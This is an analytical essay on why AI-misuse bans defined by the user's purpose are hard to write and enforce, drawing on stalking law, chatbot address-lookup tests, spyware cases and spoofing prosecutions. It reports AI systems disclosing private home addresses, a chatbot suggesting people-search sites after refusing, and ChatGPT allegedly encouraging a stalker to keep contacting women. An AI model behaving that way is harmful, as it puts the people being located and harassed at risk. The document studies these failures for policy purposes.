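# Banning AI misuse by its purpose: why intent is hard to write into rules and hard to detect

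## When only the purpose separates use from misuse

Laws and company policies forbid many uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Some bans name a kind of output, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Others name an aim, such as stalking someone, manipulating a market or wearing down an opponent with lawsuits. A system can do the same work for a stalker as for a customer with ordinary business. An intent-defined category is a class of forbidden uses that differ from permitted ones only in the user's purpose. Such categories appear in criminal and civil law, export control, the newer AI statutes and usage policies, which are the contract terms that list what an AI company's customers may not do with its models.

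Different people might ask an AI model to find the same woman's home address, her workplace and the hours she keeps. A process server, whose job is to hand people court papers in person, might ask because a lawsuit cannot go forward until she has them. An adoptee might ask because she is his birth mother. A violent former partner might ask because she moved away to escape him. Each time, the model searches public records and social media, rules out other people with the same name, checks the sources against one another and writes up the results. Both the requests and the answers can be identical word for word in all three cases.

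*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that starts from little more than a name and an affiliation and assembles a personal profile from public traces. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were right. The paper's list of potential users includes harassers, but also headhunters screening candidates and shopping sites trying to learn more about their customers.

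Consumer chatbots differ in how readily they help users find someone's home address. In December 2025 Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reported a test in which xAI's chatbot Grok was given the names of 33 private individuals and the word "address". It returned correct current home addresses for ten of them and work addresses for four more. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. But a chatbot that refuses may still suggest other ways to search. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, got refusals from four chatbots and then asked two of them where else to look. Gemini named several people-search sites, which compile public records and sell them for a few dollars, and which abusers have used for decades to find their victims. ChatGPT described the same kinds of source without at first naming any, and listed process servers among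 the legitimate routes. It also offered further guidance if Sherman explained the reason for the search, but a violent former partner could easily give an acceptable reason too.

### Five things a rule can turn on

Purpose is only one of the things that a rule-maker can use to draw the line, and usually the hardest to observe.

A rule can ban content whatever its purpose, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, puts generating such material on a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the context or instructions. A reviewer can apply that ban by looking only at the material, without knowing why someone wanted it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how social media platforms automate part of this work with hash matching,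 which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known abuse images.

A rule can also prohibit an act regardless of its purpose. A flat ban on giving out private home addresses would stop the former partner, but it would also stop the process server and the adoptee.

An effects test forbids conduct because of what it does or is likely to do, whatever the actor intended. For example, a ban on behaviour that would make a reasonable person afraid applies to the former partner once he starts waiting outside her office, but not to the process server. But when a chatbot handles the original search, nothing frightening has happened yet, so it would have to predict the fear.

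A rule based on consent or authorisation sorts these searches differently again. A court can authorise the process server's search, but the adoptee may have neither his mother's agreement nor anyone else's permission. The rule may therefore block him along with the former partner, however kind his intentions.

A rule based on purpose sorts all three people the way most readers would want, but to apply it, someone has to find out what each person intends.

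### What the law means by purpose

In law, a rule's mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind it requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, recognises four such states of mind, ranked from most to least culpable. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that legislatures were to use them in place of words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning.

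| Mental element | Test, as applied to a harmful result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A man looks up his former partner's address in order to attack her there |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A clerk sells him the address, sure that he will attack her but wanting only the fee |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A clerk sells it after noticing that a court has ordered him to stay away from her |
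| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | A clerk never opens the file containing the court order, as any careful clerk would have |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small slip is not enough.

In the Code, "with intent" means purposely, and knowledge is not enough. LawShelf, a provider of law courses, illustrates the difference with a woman who bombs an aeroplane to kill two of the passengers. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight, whose deaths she is certain of but does not want, knowingly. The distinction matters to anyone who supplies a tool, because a supplier can know what a customer is doing without sharing the customer's aim.

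Two further provisions make the mental elements easier to establish than they look. First, a conditional purpose generally still counts, so the former partner who means to hurt the woman only if she refuses to come back has the purpose of hurting her. Second, where a rule requires knowledge of a fact, it is enough that the person is aware the fact is highly probable, unless they actually believe it is false. A seller who strongly suspects the truth therefore cannot avoid liability by declining to confirm it.

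Motive, by contrast, is the reason a person acts, and most criminal offences do not depend on it. If one man frightens his former partner because he is jealous and another because she owes him money, a court can convict both of the same offence. A further intent is an aim beyond the act itself that the rule expressly requires. The textbook example is burglary, which consists of entering a building in order to commit a crime inside. The wording of a rule determines whether a wish is a motive or a further intent. Revenge is only a motive for an assault, but under a ban on searching for people "in order to take revenge", a prosecutor must prove it. Like burglary, many intent-defined categories combine an act that may be lawful with an aim that makes it wrong.

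### Why such rules may fail

The first of two objections to such rules is that a ban worded by purpose covers too much, covers too little or requires proof that nobody can provide. The address search shows how each could happen. A ban on searches "that could help a stalker" would also block the process server. A ban limited to searches made in order to injure would miss the former partner who says he only wants to talk, and perhaps believes it. A ban on searches whose *main* purpose is harassment would require a prosecutor to prove both what he wanted and which of his aims was the main one.

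The claim about enforcement is that a monitor, whether a person or a program, cannot see a user's purpose, only what the user typed and what the model sent back. If the user gives a reason, a false one can look the same as a true one. Anthropic accepts that Claude typically cannot verify users' stated intentions. It holds that unverified reasons still matter, because they make an innocent or a malicious reading more likely, and because a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

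OpenAI met the same difficulty in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked for the same technical information. OpenAI had trained its o3 model to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, and the model answered one prompt in full but refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused instead on whether the output would make harm materially easier. The model still refuses when a user clearly states a wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

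This works well where a general answer is useful and only a detailed one is dangerous, but an address has no general version. That may partly explain the privacy results in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Privacy was among the weakest areas both for staying safe across all three versions and for giving useful, safe help with the ambiguous one. The test was also easier than real use, because the malicious version signalled its purpose, which a stalker has no reason to do.

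In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers focus on writing better refusals rather than detecting intent. They paired identical questions with good and bad motives. For example, one participant might ask how to gather someone's family history as a genealogist, and another as a blackmailer. The 480 participants reacted far better to vague, general answers than to flat refusals, and their assigned motive made almost no difference to their ratings. This is useful advice for keeping customers, but the study measured how users felt about the replies, and satisfying users who have bad motives is a poor safety goal.

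The enforcement claim has a clear counter-example. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, he began in March by describing the break-up, her interests and the places she often went. An officer who read two months of his messages saw rehearsal and planning in them rather than vague venting. The woman had also kept screenshots of many of the messages he sent her. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reported the outcome in August. Some users, then, do type their purpose into the chat, and the claim that deserves testing is the narrower one about users who keep their aims to themselves.

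### What a blunt restriction costs

A company that cannot tell the three searchers apart can help them all, turn them all away or give all of them something in between. Anderljung and Hazell gave this problem its name, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and restricting a capability can cost more good use than the misuse it prevents is worth. They propose to judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

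- Value Ratio = (number of misuses × average harm of each) ÷ (number of uses × average value of each)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a good use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys value. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness turns the fraction upside down. The equation is the version that fits the rest of the argument, in which a high ratio is good.)

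Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people ask for an address, ten of them mean harm, and each harmful request does 20 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. The Value Ratio is 200 ÷ 990, or about 0.2. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 90 ÷ 30, or 3. The product of the two ratios is about 0.6, so the filter does more damage than it prevents.

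If all the requests are identical, a filter that relies only on the request can do no better than chance. It blocks the same share of both groups, so the Targetedness Ratio falls to 1. The decision then depends only on the Value Ratio, and blocking is worthwhile only if the bad searches together do more harm than all the others do good. In this example, each bad search must be about a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary search is useful. The better people disguise misuse that is defined by intent, the more the decision to block depends on these stakes rather than on the filter's accuracy.

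Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them, so that each answer works as a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would use them to do harm. Others are fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the harm they could do is small. By that reasoning, a blanket refusal to look up home addresses is defensible, since the worst outcome is a murder and a process server has other ways to find people. A blanket refusal to write persuasive emails is much harder to justify. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, a fraudster's message can read just like ordinary marketing.

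Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act late where possible, by limiting the harm or punishing the person responsible, because more facts are available by then, including what the user did with the output. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, gives the example of restricting a capability by banning all text about violence, which would also stop people from writing or analysing fiction. They think such restrictions are most warranted when the potential harm is very large, when later measures do not work well enough alone, or when the restriction can single out misuse.

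### Four questions to ask of any such rule

1. What purpose does the text name? "To harm", "to harass" and "to locate" would each catch a different set of searches.
2. Whose purpose is it? It may be the aim of the person typing, of a client behind that person, or of the company that built or sold the tool.
3. Which facts stand in for it? Investigators rarely have a confession, so they rely on objective proxies, observable facts that they use in place of purpose, such as how often a trader cancels orders or whether the person in a picture agreed to it.
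4. Who can see those facts, and when? The AI company has the address search as it happens but probably knows nothing of the court order against the man who typed it. The court that made the order may learn of the search only after he has used the address.

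## Stalking: lawful searches that add up to a crime

A man may legally look up his former partner's address, join her gym, phone her workplace and write about her online. A stalking law has to cover the man who does all this to frighten her without covering the many people who do one or two of these things for ordinary reasons. Most such laws require a mental element, a repeated pattern of behaviour and an effect on the victim. They differ mainly in how strict the mental element is.

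### The parts of the US offence

The federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, applies only if the accused intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to place her under surveillance with intent to do one of those things. An insurance investigator who follows a claimant for a week intends to watch her but not to harass her, so he commits no offence under this section.

The statute has two branches. The first covers people who travel across state lines, and a single episode of frightening conduct on such a trip can be enough to violate it, under the wording in WomensLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2261A. Stalking*. The second covers people who use the post, the phone or the internet, and it requires a "course of conduct", which federal law defines as two or more acts that show "a continuity of purpose".

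Under either branch, the conduct must also meet one of two tests. It must either put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury to herself, someone close to her, or her pet or horse, or it must cause, attempt to cause, or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Because expected distress counts, a man can be guilty before his victim finds out what he is doing.

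A man who asks a chatbot where his former partner lives has therefore not yet committed the online form of the offence, even if he states his intent in full, because he has performed only one act.

The word "harass" is vague, and in *United States v. Yung* (2022) the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania interpreted it narrowly. After a law school rejected him, Yung ran a long online campaign against the graduate who had interviewed him. The court upheld his conviction but held that, under the intent requirement, to intimidate someone means to put that person in fear of death or bodily injury, and to harass someone means to cause distress by threats, intimidation or something similar. The judges thought a broader reading would have criminalized speech that the Constitution protects.

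### How a pattern proves a purpose

Prosecutors usually infer a stalker's intent from his actions, their order and the warnings he had already received. For example, *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (Nestoryak, 2025) lays out the FBI's evidence against Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, on three counts of cyberstalking. One count concerns the owner of a yoga studio.

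The studio cancelled Dadig's membership in July 2025 because of his behaviour towards female clients. Police told him to stay away, and he promised to. In August he came back, stood outside and threatened to sue the owner. The mall that housed the studio then banned him. He posted the owner's name and photograph on Instagram and wrote that mall security could not save her "when judgment day comes". In October he posted a video of himself in a hat with the studio's logo, singing "I remember everything". A week later he tried to book a class at another fitness business in the same mall.

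The video shows a man singing in a hat, and the booking was a routine request to an exercise studio. Both look sinister only to someone who knows about the ban, the promise and the threat.

Some invented numbers show how weak signals add up. A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in harmful conduct than in innocent conduct. Suppose that one in 1,000 customers who fall out with a studio goes on to harass its staff, and that each of five acts, such as calling from a new number, has a likelihood ratio of 3. One of these acts raises the chance that the customer is a harasser from 0.1% to about 0.3%. All five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance to about 20%. (This assumes that the acts are independent, which exaggerates the result, because an innocent man with one reason to phone may well phone twice.)

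Coming back after a police warning has a ratio well above 3, because few innocent customers would do it. The warning also makes it hard for the man to claim later that he did not realise the woman wanted to be left alone.

Court orders go further, because they can make purpose irrelevant. Another of Dadig's victims obtained an order that barred him from mentioning her on social media or on his podcast. In October he reposted an old episode about her, and police arrested him for it. To show a breach, they did not need to know whether he wanted to frighten her, attract listeners or defend his reputation. In the federal case, each charge that involves a breach of such an order carries a minimum of 12 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025).

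This is a good substitute for proof of intent, but a woman can usually get an order only after the man has done enough to alarm her.

### What a harasser ought to know

The law in England and Wales depends less on the harasser's state of mind. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible "knows or ought to know" that it does. They ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress, and conduct towards one person must take place on at least two occasions. In 2012, Parliament added a separate stalking offence with the same knowledge test. Its examples include following someone, watching them and monitoring their internet use.

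The difference matters most when a man sincerely says he only wants to talk to the woman he is pursuing. Under the federal statute, an American prosecutor has to prove that he meant to harass or intimidate her. An English prosecutor can accept his account of his feelings and still win if a reasonable person would have known that he was harassing her. In *R v Colohan* (2001), the Court of Appeal applied this test to a man with schizophrenia who had written threatening letters to his member of Parliament, and held that the reasonable person does not share the defendant's illness.

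Such a test could catch a process server who calls at the same house five times, because his visits may well distress the person inside. The Act therefore exempts conduct that the law authorises, that was reasonable in the circumstances, or whose purpose was to prevent or detect crime.

The US Constitution's protection of free speech limits how far a state can go in this direction. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado whom he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, and each time he opened a new account. In some messages he chatted as though they were friends. In one he asked, "Was that you in the white Jeep?" In others he told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him under a stalking law that covered repeated messages if they would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress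 and did cause the recipient such distress. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he understood how his messages came across.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a state that punishes threats must prove the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threatening violence. People who fear that a jury might misread them may keep quiet even when their speech is lawful, and requiring proof of the speaker's mental state gives them some room for error. The majority chose recklessness over purpose or knowledge because a higher standard would have let too many people who frighten others go unpunished. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought a reasonable-person test already protected innocent speakers, since it takes account of context as well as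 words.

The ruling did not decide what a state must prove when the crime is the contact itself. Colorado had prosecuted the messages as threats, so their content was the issue. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that a stalking charge based on repeated unwanted contact raises fewer free speech concerns. So a state might still use a reasonable-person test against someone who phones a woman 200 times and says nothing. *Counterman* also changed little for the federal statute, which already requires intent.

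Recklessness is a useful middle position for this kind of offence. Prosecutors do not need to show what Counterman wanted from the singer, and each time she blocked him, he had more reason to suspect he was frightening her.

### When the harasser claims a good purpose

A rule can also make purpose a defence, which the harasser then relies on. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Willoughby, who had spent years accusing his former employer, Hayes, of fraud. He wrote repeatedly to the police and other public bodies, and continued long after investigators had found nothing in his allegations. Hayes sued for harassment. Willoughby relied on the exception for preventing or detecting crime, and he seems to have sincerely believed that he was doing so.

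If sincerity were enough, the most obsessive harassers would have the best defence. Requiring the purpose to be reasonable would also have been a problem, because the Act already has a separate exception for reasonable conduct. Lord Sumption, for the majority, chose a test between sincerity and reasonableness. The harasser must have thought rationally about the material that suggested a crime, and concluded that his conduct was a suitable way to prevent or detect it. He may be wrong, even unreasonably wrong, but his conduct must have some logical connection to the evidence. Willoughby lost the case because, by the end, his campaign no longer had any such connection.

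Lord Reed dissented because Parliament had written "purpose" without qualification, and he objected to judges adding a condition that made more people guilty of a crime. That is a fair objection to how the majority read the statute, but their test is more useful to anyone assessing a stated reason. Under that test, the conduct has to fit the reason given, which an outsider can check. A process server needs a current address only until he has handed over the papers. If he is still asking about the woman's gym a month later, serving papers no longer explains his conduct.

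### Tools made for spying

Federal law also regulates some of the tools that stalkers use. Section 2512 of Title 18 bans making, selling or advertising a device if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove what any particular buyer wanted.

The clearest cases involve sellers who described their own market. StealthGenie was a phone app that let buyers secretly listen to someone else's calls and read their messages. According to its business plan, most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating. Its chief executive pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid a $500,000 fine. In January 2026, the founder of pcTattletale, another spyware company, pleaded guilty to charges that included selling and advertising surveillance software for unlawful use.

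Most of the software that abusers use is harder to classify. Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, searched the web and app stores as an abuser might, starting with phrases about tracking a partner and following the search engines' suggestions. Using machine learning and manual checks, they identified several hundred apps that could be used to spy on a partner. Only dozens were overt spyware. Most were dual-use apps with a legitimate function, such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child. The researchers also wrote to developers' support staff, posing as a woman who asked whether her husband would notice that she was tracking him. Most who replied raised no objection.

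App stores have since tightened their rules, so those counts describe an older market. More recent work suggests that whether an app hides itself is a better test than its advertised purpose. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental control apps from Google's Play Store with 20 that users had to install from elsewhere. The apps from outside the store tended to conceal themselves on the phone and had fewer features that a parent would need. Eight of them matched known technical signs of stalkerware. Concealment helps distinguish the two uses because a stalker usually depends on secrecy, while a parent can still use a monitoring app that the child knows about.

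Neither test restricts a general AI model much. The profiling agent that Chen and colleagues described reads public pages and intercepts nothing, so section 2512 does not apply to it. A prosecutor also could not easily argue that a system is primarily useful for stalking when it also screens job candidates.

### What the chatbots showed in court

Nestoryak's affidavit supported all three counts against Dadig without mentioning AI. Less than a month later, a grand jury indicted him on 14 counts involving 11 women, and the indictment described his use of ChatGPT. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* quotes those passages at length. Dadig called the chatbot his "therapist" and his "best friend". He asked it what his future wife would be like and where she was. According to the indictment, it replied that he might meet her at a gym. By his account,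 it also told him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathered, and encouraged him to continue his podcast because "haters" meant money.

Much of this comes from what Dadig said on the podcast, so it may be a flattering version of what ChatGPT wrote. Even if his account is accurate, a monitor who read only those exchanges would have learned little beyond his wish to get married. Many lonely people ask where they might meet a partner, and a gym is a sensible answer.

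He probably did want that, but it made no difference to his guilt. When Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, prosecutors told the court that he had a romantic interest in many of the women and had acted with intent to harass and intimidate them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). The reported questions to ChatGPT show only the romantic interest, which was his motive. The evidence of intent came from podcasts where he talked about breaking women's jaws and fingers, from his visits to their homes and workplaces, and from the orders he ignored. A judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison, WPXI reports in *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

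The indictment also alleges that Dadig "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior", as Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. That allegation concerns the chatbot's influence on him and doesn't show that his messages would have revealed what he was doing.

*United States v. Florence* involved a more direct use of AI. James Florence, an information technology professional in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which he admitted, describes how he targeted women he knew with impersonation accounts, hacked passwords and faked nude images. Between September 2023 and July 2024, he also built at least three chatbots on two platforms in the name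 of one victim and gave them her personal and professional details. If a stranger asked one of the chatbots where she lived, it could give her real home address and invite him over.

The rest of Florence's campaign made his intent easy to prove. He posted the same woman's pictures, driving licence and address with captions that urged strangers to humiliate her and spread the images. He used at least 30 accounts against her and linked some of his posts to her real account so that she would see them. Investigators counted about 1,100 Google searches that combined another victim's name with sexual or degrading terms. He had also set up alerts on a site that compiles personal data, so that he would learn of any change in two of the women's biographical details. These alerts were the most ordinary thing he did, since a recruiter or a distant cousin might set one up too. A judge sentenced him to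 nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025).

The chatbots' instructions alone would almost have been enough to expose Florence, because a sexual persona with a real woman's name and home address is alarming whatever its maker's purpose. The platform would still have needed to know that the woman existed, that the address was hers and that she had not built the persona herself. It could have checked these facts about identity and consent without knowing Florence's aims. A ban on putting a private person's address into a persona without her agreement would have covered all three chatbots. No comparable rule would have covered Dadig's questions about his future wife.

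The Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI presents the opposite problem, since his messages made his aim plain. He told ChatGPT that he planned to wait by his former girlfriend's car after volleyball practice and shoot her, according to *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). But a man who describes such a plan only to a chatbot has not yet harassed anyone, so the stalking charge depended on what he had sent her. He had texted her from disposable numbers, and at least once he sent only the name of her gym while she was inside it, according to *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* (Berrien). Detectives compared the anonymous texts she had kept with the chat records and found details that pointed to him (Colton). Police then used the chats to argue that the threats were credible.

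Even these logs left some doubt about how far he meant to go. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought weapons, but his lawyer said he owned no guns and had been going through a mental health crisis. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction, with the victim's agreement, and imposed eight years of probation.

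Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that chat logs leave "no guessing" about what a person intended. That is true of the Florida messages but not of Dadig's questions. The reporters found chatbot logs cited in only 12 court cases over two years, and lawyers have little reason to cite a log unless it is revealing. The cases that reach the news therefore make chat logs look more informative than they usually are.

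A civil suit in California suggests that victims can also provide evidence. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her former boyfriend's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". She says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she is right, the company had both his chats and her description of what he was doing to her, far more than it could learn from a search for an address.

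Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May. The order works like the ones against Dadig. While it lasts, OpenAI does not have to judge the purpose of his requests, because he may not use the account. He could still try to open another account, as Counterman did each time the singer blocked him.

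## Market manipulation: orders placed with intent to cancel

Spoofing means placing an order that one already plans to cancel, usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Placing and cancelling orders are both lawful, so the crime depends on what the trader planned. That plan is unusually easy to infer because exchanges record every order and a trader can repeat a pattern thousands of times a day. A stalker's pattern, by comparison, can take months to form, and the evidence ends up scattered across phones, police files and podcasts.

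### How a spoof makes money

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose a trader holds ten commodity contracts, each covering 1,000 units, and wants to sell them at $10.02 a unit. Buyers are offering at most $9.99.

| Price | Orders already in the book | Orders the trader adds |
|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | None | Sell 10 |
| $10.01 | Sell 20 | None |
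| $10.00 | Sell 20 | None |
| $9.99 | Buy 20 | Buy 200 |
| $9.98 | Buy 25 | Buy 200 |
| $9.97 | Buy 20 | Buy 200 |

Before he arrived, the book showed orders to buy 65 contracts and sell 40. Now it shows orders to buy 665 and sell 50. Other traders, many of them computer programs, take this as a sign that the price is about to rise. They hurry to buy the 40 contracts at $10.00 and $10.01, then his ten at $10.02. He immediately cancels his orders to buy 600.

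Next he runs the scheme in reverse. He enters a small order to buy ten contracts at $9.99 and large orders to sell at higher prices. When the price drops, he gets his ten contracts back and has made three cents on each of 10,000 units, or $300. His main risk is that someone accepts a large order before he cancels it. A single sale of 200 contracts at $9.99 would leave him with an unwanted position worth almost $2 million.

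A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. She could enter the same orders as the spoofer. Suppose a customer has just bought most of her contracts, so she has ten left to sell and wants 600 more. A second later the price of a related commodity falls. Her bids are now too high, so she cancels them. The exchange's records show the same small sale and the same cancelled bids for 600 contracts. Unlike the spoofer, though, she wanted someone to accept her bids when she placed them.

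### The American ban

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The statute, 7 U.S.C. § 6c(a)(5)(C), defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with "the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts. The trader must have that intent when placing the order, so a market maker who places orders intending to trade and later changes her mind is not spoofing, even if she cancels often.

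This is a further intent, but an unusually narrow one. Prosecutors have to prove what the trader planned to do with the order, but the definition does not require them to show that he wanted to deceive anyone or succeeded in moving the price. He has usually either carried out the plan or not within seconds, so his intent is much easier to check against the record than an intent to "harass".

The ban on spoofing has a stricter intent requirement than two related bans quoted in guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges. One prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period. The other prohibits violating bids or offers, which means passing over the best available price, and mentions no state of mind. For spoofing, the CFTC must show some intent "beyond recklessness" even in a civil case, according to *Spoofing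 US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding. A recklessness standard would threaten ordinary market making, because traders who cancel most of their orders know that some may mislead people.

### How prosecutors proved Coscia's plan

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted at trial under the provision. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), where Judge Ripple set out the evidence.

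For about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. In one round, he sold five copper contracts after placing large orders to buy at slightly lower prices. He then entered orders to sell 184 contracts, bought five back at a lower price and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over the ten weeks, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. One trading firm testified that it lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another that it lost $10,000 in an hour.

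His lawyers argued that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders, so his cancellations proved nothing. The prosecution's figures were more specific than that:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share that traded on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
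| Share open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders |

One quick cancellation is weak evidence of spoofing. If Coscia is typical of spoofers, about 99% of their large orders disappear within a second, compared with 35% of everyone else's, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Ten in a row would have a ratio of about 30,000 if they were independent, but they aren't, because an honest firm whose program is set to cancel quickly would do so every time.

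Comparing Coscia's large orders with his small ones answers that objection. A program that was merely quick to cancel should withdraw orders of every size, but his large orders hardly ever traded while his small ones often did. John Redman, the Intercontinental Exchange's director of compliance, testified that Coscia was the only trader his team examined for that period whose cancellation rates differed so much between small and large orders.

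Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once the small order had traded, or as soon as part of a large order traded. Honest firms sometimes cancel the rest of an order after part of it trades, because the trade may mean that a better-informed trader has arrived. But Coscia's software did not cancel his small orders when they partly traded. When the CFTC's lawyers asked him why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

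Coscia also argued that the statute was too vague to be constitutional. He said Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks as though the industry had an agreed meaning for it, when it had none. Ripple replied that the words in brackets after the term define it, so industry usage did not matter. Coscia then said that nothing tangible separated his intent from that of other traders who cancel, which left prosecutors free to pick whom they liked. The court held that someone whose conduct falls squarely within a ban cannot complain about how it might apply to others. It added that the intent requirement limits prosecutors, because they can charge a person only if they believe a jury will find that the person had planned to cancel.

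If prosecutors infer intent from trading records, the intent requirement restrains them only as far as honest and dishonest traders leave different records. In Coscia's case the difference was easy to see, and Park's testimony confirmed the result. A spoofer who writes his own software, varies the size of his orders and lets a few large ones trade would leave a much less distinctive record. Peikin and Tunis (2018), in *When Is a Bid or Offer a 'Spoof'?*, complained that the Supreme Court had left the statute vague by declining to hear Coscia's case.

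Ripple's opinion distinguishes Coscia's large orders, which he designed to avoid trading, from lawful orders placed by people who want the trade if their conditions are met. The distinction matters because some lawful orders carry an instruction to cancel, such as a "fill-or-kill" order, which disappears unless someone accepts all of it at once. Almost every trader also means to cancel if the price moves the wrong way. If a conditional plan to cancel were enough for guilt, as a conditional purpose generally is under the *Model Penal Code*, nearly everyone on an exchange would be a criminal. An investigator should therefore look at what the trader does when someone starts to accept the order.

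### Why the regulator lost against Wilson

In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the regulator lost even though the defendant admitted that he had tried to move a price. Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, held a large position in a thinly traded interest-rate contract. The exchange used bids from a 15-minute window near the end of the day to set the official price. DRW placed high bids in that window. Nobody accepted them, but the official price rose, and so did the payments DRW received on its position.

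The CFTC sued Wilson under the older ban on manipulation, which requires an artificial price and an intent to create one. Wilson believed the official price was too low because other traders had misunderstood how the contract worked. He bid less than he thought the contract was worth, and he was willing to buy at those prices. Judge Richard Sullivan did not consider a price artificial when it reflected genuine bids. He also thought the CFTC's case was nearly circular, since its main reason for calling the price artificial was that Wilson had meant to influence it.

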